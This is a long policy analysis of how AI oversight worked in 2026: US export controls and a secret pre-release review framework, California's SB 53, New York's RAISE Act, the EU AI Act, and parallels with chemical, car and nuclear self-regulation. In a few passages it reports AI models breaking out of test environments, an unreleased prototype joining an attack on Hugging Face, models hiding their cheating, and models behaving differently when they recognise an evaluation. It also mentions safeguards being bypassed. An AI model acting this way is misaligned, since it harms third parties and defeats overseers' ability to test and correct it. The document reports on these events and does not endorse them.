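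The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company argued that the technique exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later named eight models that had reproduced the most serious result, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could test its claim about the other models. The government did not publish its reasons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports, based on anonymous sources, that the government may have feared a China-linked group would exploit the flaw.

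Anthropic made substantial commitments to get the controls lifted. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and on 30 June the government removed the controls. According to The Next Web, the conditions required Anthropic to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research.

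The company also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter blocked more harmless coding requests too, which inconvenienced customers in order to fix something Anthropic considered routine defensive work. Government pressure led to this change, but it is unclear whether the change made anyone safer.

Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. If the two models would have added 10% to its May revenue, the suspension cost roughly $240 million. The loss may have been smaller, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models, but the company could not have known on 12 June that the ban would last less than three weeks. It was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed that plan. Anthropic's commercial success had therefore given it more to lose by resisting.

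### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to accept a similar restriction but did not require it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identifies the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

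OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news."

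The administration cleared the model on 8 July, and OpenAI released it broadly the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Legal force | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Procurement powers, disputed in court | Anthropic contested the designation |
| Between 9 and 12 June | Asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | None | Resisted |
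| 12 June | Imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding order | Suspended both models worldwide |
| 25 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None | Launched it to about 20 partners |
| 30 June | Lifted the export controls | Ended the order, with conditions | Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day |
| 8 July | Cleared GPT-5.6 | None | Released it broadly the next day |

Anthropic resisted a request and received a binding order within days, while OpenAI agreed to a request and waited 13 days. Any developer comparing the two cases would conclude that agreeing is less damaging, although two cases can't establish a rule and the government may have had different worries about each model.

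### Who gets a model first

The government gained influence over which customers got early access as well as over release dates. Anthropic needed government approval before restoring American organizations' access to Mythos 5, and the Associated Press reports in *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (2026) that it remained limited to approved groups after Fable returned. In September, the White House asked developers not to give new models to AISI before American officials had tested them.

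There is a good security reason for such lists, because a bank or power company that can use a strong hacking model before criminals do has time to find and repair its own weaknesses. Early access also helps a company against its competitors, so officials who control the list can reward some businesses and exclude others. Conner imagines an administration giving an advanced model to one party's national committee before an election and refusing it to the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders could not check because the lists are secret.

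Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an official index of 28 communications, dated 25 June to 17 September, telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access. Officials were therefore clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the process.

### The unpublished framework

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Data Privacy + Security Insider relays a report that the government had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. On 4 August officials presented the final version to those companies and several others, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to it.

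The public knows about the framework mainly from people briefed on that meeting. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review and want a model that is nearly ready for release. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access.

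The limits on employees could improve oversight. Developers often use a model internally long before they sell it, and an unreleased OpenAI prototype took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the developer little time to fix a serious flaw before the planned launch.

The White House has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. One official told Axios that the administration would not broadcast a document to everybody merely because it was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's filing. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since a developer that knew the exact thresholds could train a model to score just below them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worried American officials. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the executive order classifies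 the benchmarks and the threshold, not the framework. The government could have published the rules on deadlines, confidentiality and the choice of partners without revealing any test questions.

Test results can be just as hard to see. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong." Readers can't tell from a company's summary how long the testers worked or what they tried. In 2024 the American institute published its own account of how it got around Claude's safeguards, which gave readers much more to judge.

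### The lawsuit for disclosure

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four parts of the government on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies took part and what law authorized the process, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Later that month, Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute.

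The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the result as "very partly" revealing. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had identified under a narrowed request, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

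The government cited the exemption for classified national security information as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, unless the government classified it afterward or only part of it is secret. The government withheld the lists of partners on the ground that the customer lists companies had submitted were confidential. It identified a draft executive order from May as the record of the framework's legal authority, and withheld that too. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

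### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exemption changes little for Chinese developers. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework depends on companies wanting the government's "good graces," which Chinese developers do not need. But an American developer could give the government access to an open-weight model before publishing it, just as it could with a closed one, so the exemption was not technically necessary.

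The exemption gives open-weight developers a time advantage. Suppose an open-weight rival matches a new closed model 90 days after the closed model is ready for sale. A 30-day review followed by a 13-day preview would shorten the closed model's lead from 90 days to 47. The loss would be smaller if the rival learns from the closed model's public answers, because a later launch would then delay the rival too.

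Nolan reports that some open-weight developers fear the opposite effect, with customers preferring closed models that appear to have government approval. That appearance could matter more to a bank or hospital than a month's delay, especially if the open-weight developer has no way to submit its own model. Which is stronger probably depends on the customer, and no public sales figures distinguish the two effects.

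The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. A company could avoid federal review by publishing its model's weights, and officials could not then have the model withdrawn as they did with Fable. Administration officials seem to have recognized this gap. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

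### Voluntary review, de facto licensing or emergency power

The White House's position that participation is voluntary has some support. No known rule penalizes a company for staying out of the framework, and OpenAI was legally free to reject the request about GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing and warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The administration can also argue that the export controls were a separate response to a specific danger, and that it lifted them once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

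Critics reply that no company can safely refuse after what happened to Anthropic. They call the result de facto licensing, meaning that no law requires approval for a release but companies cannot safely go ahead without it. Conner makes this argument from the left. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the result appeared likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance.

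The licensing criticism fits the events of June and July better than the White House's description does, because two leading developers needed official approval before they could sell a new model freely. It is less clear whether developers still needed approval in the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI launched several models after August, but without access to the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved each one or just did not object.

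Many critics of the process still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the executive order creates the basis for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory.

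This is the most persuasive of the three positions. A model that could help criminals shut down a hospital might do great harm before a legislature or court had time to act, so officials need some power to act quickly. But they don't need to keep their evidence secret afterward. The government could have stopped Fable for a few days, then given Anthropic the evidence in writing and asked a judge to approve a longer ban. Anthropic would have been restricted just as quickly, and others could have learned what sort of finding justifies a restriction.

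### What compliance under threat reveals

A company that complies under threat reveals little about its willingness to cooperate. In the earlier example, accepting one expensive request raised the probability that a developer was committed from 50% to about 82%. If the threat of a ban makes an opportunist comply 85% of the time instead of 20%, accepting the request raises that probability to only about 51%. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the promises Anthropic made to get its models back are therefore weak evidence of commitment.

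Anthropic's earlier conduct is more informative because by June it had worked with the US government on testing before release for nearly two years, mostly without any comparable threat. Before launching Fable, it had also let American and British government testers look for weaknesses in the safeguards. But it resisted when officials then wanted the model withdrawn. That could mean it would put sales before safety, or that it considered the evidence weak. The public record does not show which, because the government never published its case.

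No voluntary test by a government institute is publicly known to have constrained a launch. The order did constrain a developer, but it followed a report from Amazon's researchers rather than a CAISI evaluation, so it is not evidence that the testing agreements had become binding in practice.

Threats could also make testing less informative. If a minor flaw can lead to a worldwide ban, a developer has a reason to tell testers less, and a business partner may hesitate to report what its researchers find. Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of such flaws, partly to give governments an agreed standard for when to act. A clear standard would make it less risky to disclose minor flaws.

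### If the threat disappeared

A later president could cancel the arrangement in a day, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI when he took office in January 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the American institute through 2025 and fixed flaws that CAISI found. Google, however, released Gemini 2.5 Pro two months after Trump took office without first giving it to AISI. Testing that helps a developer improve its product seems likely to continue after political pressure eases, though perhaps not always on time.

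Government control over launch dates and customer lists would probably not survive without the threat. OpenAI and Anthropic both objected to this control while complying with it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that both were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified process. They had an incentive to prefer predictable rules, but the request also suggests they did not reject government review altogether.

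A court defeat would have narrower effects. The company Legion LegalTech had sued over the June directive before Protect Democracy filed its suit. Congress has not clearly authorized any agency to license AI models, and courts often require such authorization before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance. If judges treat a model's output as protected speech, they might also demand clear standards and prompt review. But courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the government could argue that the case became moot when it lifted the controls.

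Even if the government lost in court, it could still use procurement and informal requests. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) observes that the executive order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and one that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has a reason not to sue. But a ruling against export controls on models would remove the most frightening penalty. By the earlier calculation, a company that no longer feared a ban would gain $140 million by refusing a two-week delay.

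## Laws that turn voluntary practices into duties

A statutory duty, unlike an informal request or an executive order, lasts until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. California, New York and the European Union have written parts of voluntary oversight into law. These laws mostly require developers to keep doing what the leading ones already did by choice, such as publishing safety frameworks and system cards. None gives a government tester the right to examine a model before release.

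### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

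The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very capable model and little revenue therefore doesn't have to publish a framework, but it must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card. Under the law, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, so calling a release experimental does not postpone the deadline. If this rule had applied in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the computing threshold, Google would have broken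 it by publishing the model card three weeks late.

The law requires a company's framework to describe its capability thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum for either. A company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could have dropped its pause pledge on those terms. The law may not have applied to that pledge at all, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described the RSP as its voluntary policy. However, the law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith, so a company that abandons a promise can't safely claim to be keeping it.

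Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the confidentiality of these summaries among the changes lawmakers made to the bill, along with a narrower definition of reportable incidents and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported the bill.

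### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amended version copies California's definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and release reports.

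The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write further rules. Hochul's office put the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

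*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This resembles a license, but the developer does not have to convince anyone that the model is safe.

Two further proposals would regulate matters the act leaves to companies. A New York State Senate bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*, would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, with regulations due by July 2028. Another Senate bill would require each large developer to hire an outsider every year to check whether it had followed its own framework.

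### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based. Every developer must document its models and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

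A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice drafted by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing reduces paperwork and gives companies more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

Signatories to the code with the most advanced models write their own safety frameworks, as in California, and can revise them. But they have to send each new version to the European Commission's AI Office, which can fine them if their safeguards fall short of the law. The code also calls for evaluations by independent outside evaluators whom the company chooses, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but the law does not give it a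 general right to do so before the model goes on sale.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue |
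| Changing the framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same | Signatories notify the AI Office within 5 business days |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Signatories report to the AI Office by release |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Signatories have 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
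| Government right to test before release | None | None | No general right |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole EU code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Safety was probably not their only motive. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

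Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act." According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), xAI signed only that chapter, objecting that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Signing the safety chapter was a poor guide to xAI's practices, since the company's grade in the AI Safety Index later fell to F.

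### Fines and company revenue

California's maximum fine of $1 million is a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold. At Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of $81 billion, it is about 0.001%, or six and a half minutes of revenue. Restoring the original $10 million cap would raise the maximum to just over an hour of revenue.

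A fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $2.4 billion for Anthropic, based on their revenue run rates. California would have to prove about 2,400 separate violations to impose $2.4 billion in fines.

Even a fine limit based on turnover lags behind a company growing this fast, because the AI Act uses revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic's run rate only approached $10 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue for that year was lower, and a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $300 million. The same conduct could cost it several times as much if the Commission decided the case in 2027.

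The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would cost the company more if the model was selling well. SB 53 doesn't give that power to California's attorney general, the only official who can enforce its fines. A small fine might still matter if a court's finding embarrassed the company or helped other people sue it.

### Attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and so far no federal statute has. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to block it or Congress to preempt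 it.

Congress has considered several versions of such a law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the proposal that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither by early December.

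If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, publishing frameworks would become voluntary again. The Senate draft would replace two disclosure laws with requirements stronger than either, at least on paper.

### Disputes over SB 53

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The attorney general is not known to have taken a position. Because SB 53 holds a company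 to whatever its framework says, the company can defend itself by arguing that the wording is unclear.

The law's definitions also explain why California did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Apart from cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, an incident counts only if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The threshold for that risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which Anthropic later used in its draft bill. The attack hurt nobody. A regulator might have argued that the deception clause applied because the models had tried to hide their cheating, but it would still have had to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would have made no difference. OpenAI, which once fought the California law, has since asked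 the state to strengthen it.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the AI Office, says supervision had been very cooperative until then.

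The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies must answer, and any that ignore a request can face a second one backed by a fine. Virkkunen also said that some providers received no safety request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission, so informal cooperation can still spare a company a formal inquiry.

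OpenAI and Anthropic came under scrutiny even though both had signed the code. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was looking into the summer's escapes from test environments. According to Euronews, as cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Neither company immediately commented.

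The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which may be the companies' best defense. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the law's reporting rules, because OpenAI was running an internal test of an unreleased model. On this reading, the public learned about the attack only because the companies chose to disclose it.

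There are also good arguments that the law covers the incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents might also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

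The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol seems stronger against OpenAI, because a court could accept it without narrowing the exemption. It would not help the Commission in a case about only unreleased models. If the exemption covers such models, the law does least at the stage when developers first learn what a model can do.

### Whether legal duties reduce candor

Supporters of legislation argue that it secures cooperation that companies might otherwise withdraw. It also assures each developer that its rivals have to do the same. Critics fear that a company with a legal duty will do the minimum and stop volunteering anything else. The EU's rule on training-data summaries is the best test so far, because it applied for a year before anyone could enforce it.

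Compliance was poor during that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that three signatories of the code had released new models without the summaries they had committed to publish. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By the time enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries, including some from those three companies. Companies may have needed time, but the prospect of a fine seems to have done more to get summaries published than the legal duty or signing the code had.

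The published summaries support the critics. The lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and accused most providers of box-ticking. Some summaries were very hard to find. No company listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template calls for them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recounts that policymakers had hoped for something like a nutrition label. These summaries lack that level of detail.

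Still, a poor summary of training data is more than several of these companies had offered before. Training data is especially risky to disclose because copyright holders are suing AI developers, and any detail a company reveals could become evidence against it. Safety information carries less of that risk, and the legal minimum has not yet become the most that companies will disclose about it. Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports after SB 53 took effect, although it could have published only a release report for each model and given the state confidential summaries. It also disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

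SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to twenty specific tests can break the law by missing one, but a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate testing". Because fines are capped at $1 million, this is a weak reason for a company of Anthropic's size. Raising the cap would make the law a better deterrent but would make vague promises more attractive, unless lawmakers also set minimum standards, as the New York bill would.

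The EU investigations could discourage candor more. OpenAI and Anthropic told the public more about their accidents than California required, and the EU may now use part of what they disclosed to fine them. A developer that finds a break-in nobody else has noticed might reasonably decide to keep quiet. Küsters wants the Commission to spell out how companies should report serious incidents during pre-release testing. If reporting were clearly mandatory, companies would face a separate penalty for staying silent, and the Commission could further encourage disclosure by reducing fines for those that came forward promptly.

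## What happened in other industries when voluntary compliance became expensive

Voluntary oversight of AI is only about three years old, and for much of that time developers gave up little by taking part. Chemical companies, carmakers, nuclear operators, aircraft manufacturers and social media platforms have longer histories of voluntary commitments. Several made promises that were easy to keep at first but became harder to keep over time.

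### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. In October 1989, the US industry's trade association launched a program called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not say how much a company had to cut its pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement for ongoing waste reduction by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper.

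Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law also limited how far the companies could punish each other.

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, using federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, and in the simplest comparison they also improved more slowly. That second gap was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies,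 so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, so a member could report real progress that the program had not caused.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If companies that expected trouble cutting pollution were more likely to sign up, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly addressed this by looking at pressures elsewhere in the same company. For example, a political fight over a plant in New Jersey might push Dow Chemical to join without directly affecting pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The study estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the program, which would cancel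 three to four years of the industry's normal improvement. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller effect of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

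Self-interest may explain why members did better on accidents than on pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident also harmed the others. Routine emissions mostly harm people nearby. AI developers have behaved similarly so far. They took only days to fix flaws that exposed their customers, but there is much less evidence about what they would give up to protect everyone else.

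The industry responded to its critics. Terry Yosie, who spoke for the trade association in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents.

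These results suggest that outside audits are not enough, probably because an auditor can check only what a company has promised. If a management system has no emissions target, the auditor has little to enforce. The annual outside review in Anthropic's RSP has the same weakness, because it covers only the company's procedures.

### Carmakers and the 140-gram pledge

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, pledged to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer by 2008. That was about a quarter below the 1995 average of 186 grams, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Japanese and Korean carmakers accepted the same target for 2009. All of them hoped to avoid legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005).

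The European Commission published the results of an official test every year, so anyone could follow the companies' progress. But the target applied to the combined sales of each association's members, so no single company could break it. A company with 10% of sales that cut its own average by 10 grams would bear the whole cost but lower the group's average by only 1 gram. The pledge carried no fine, so the only penalty for missing the target was the law the companies were trying to avoid.

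The averages below come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010).

| Grams of CO2 per kilometer | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European makers (target 140 in 2008) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese makers (target 140 in 2009) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean makers (target 140 in 2009) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

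European makers comfortably met their interim 2003 target of 165 to 170 grams. They then needed to cut about 4.5 grams a year, but cut less than 1 gram a year until 2006. By 2008 they had made roughly 73% of the promised reduction. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of their target, but the Commission attributes part of the fall in emissions in 2009 to the financial crisis.

An anonymous EU source in Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal* predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams for 2008 and said it was "politically incorrect" to admit that carmakers would miss the target. The actual average was even higher. Yet the pledge would have looked like a success in its first five years, as AI developers' cooperation might have in 2024 based on their joint tests with government institutes.

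In February 2007 the European Commission announced that it would propose a binding limit on cars' CO2 emissions. European carmakers' average emissions fell by 7.4 grams per kilometre over the next two years, after falling by 2.8 grams in the previous three. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) credits the coming law along with record oil prices and new car taxes, so the threat of regulation explains only part of the change.

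The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. A company over its target had to pay for every car it sold. The rate rose to €95 per gram after the first three grams, so a company 10 grams over would owe €710 per car. Still, the companies did not lose much by breaking their promise, because the legal limit was only 10 grams below their pledge and took full effect seven years after the pledge's 2008 deadline.

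The law reduced cars' emissions far more in official tests than on the road. *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) found that official emissions fell by 14% after the policy announcement and that carmakers seemed to adopt fuel-saving technology twice as fast. But only 30% of the extra improvement showed up on the road, and the other 70% came from gaming the test. Reynaert estimates that actual emissions fell by 5%, against a goal of 18%. Car-producing countries were responsible for much of the enforcement and had little wish to be strict with their own manufacturers.

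A similar gap could open up in AI, where recent models can recognize some safety evaluations and behave differently in them. Even without intending it, a developer that trains a model until it passes a test may end up with one that is only good at passing the test. A large fine for failing would make it more tempting to stop once the model passes.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The most encouraging case is nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Each utility had good reason to care about safety at the others' plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor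 in the country, and federal law makes all operators contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance held by the plant that caused it.

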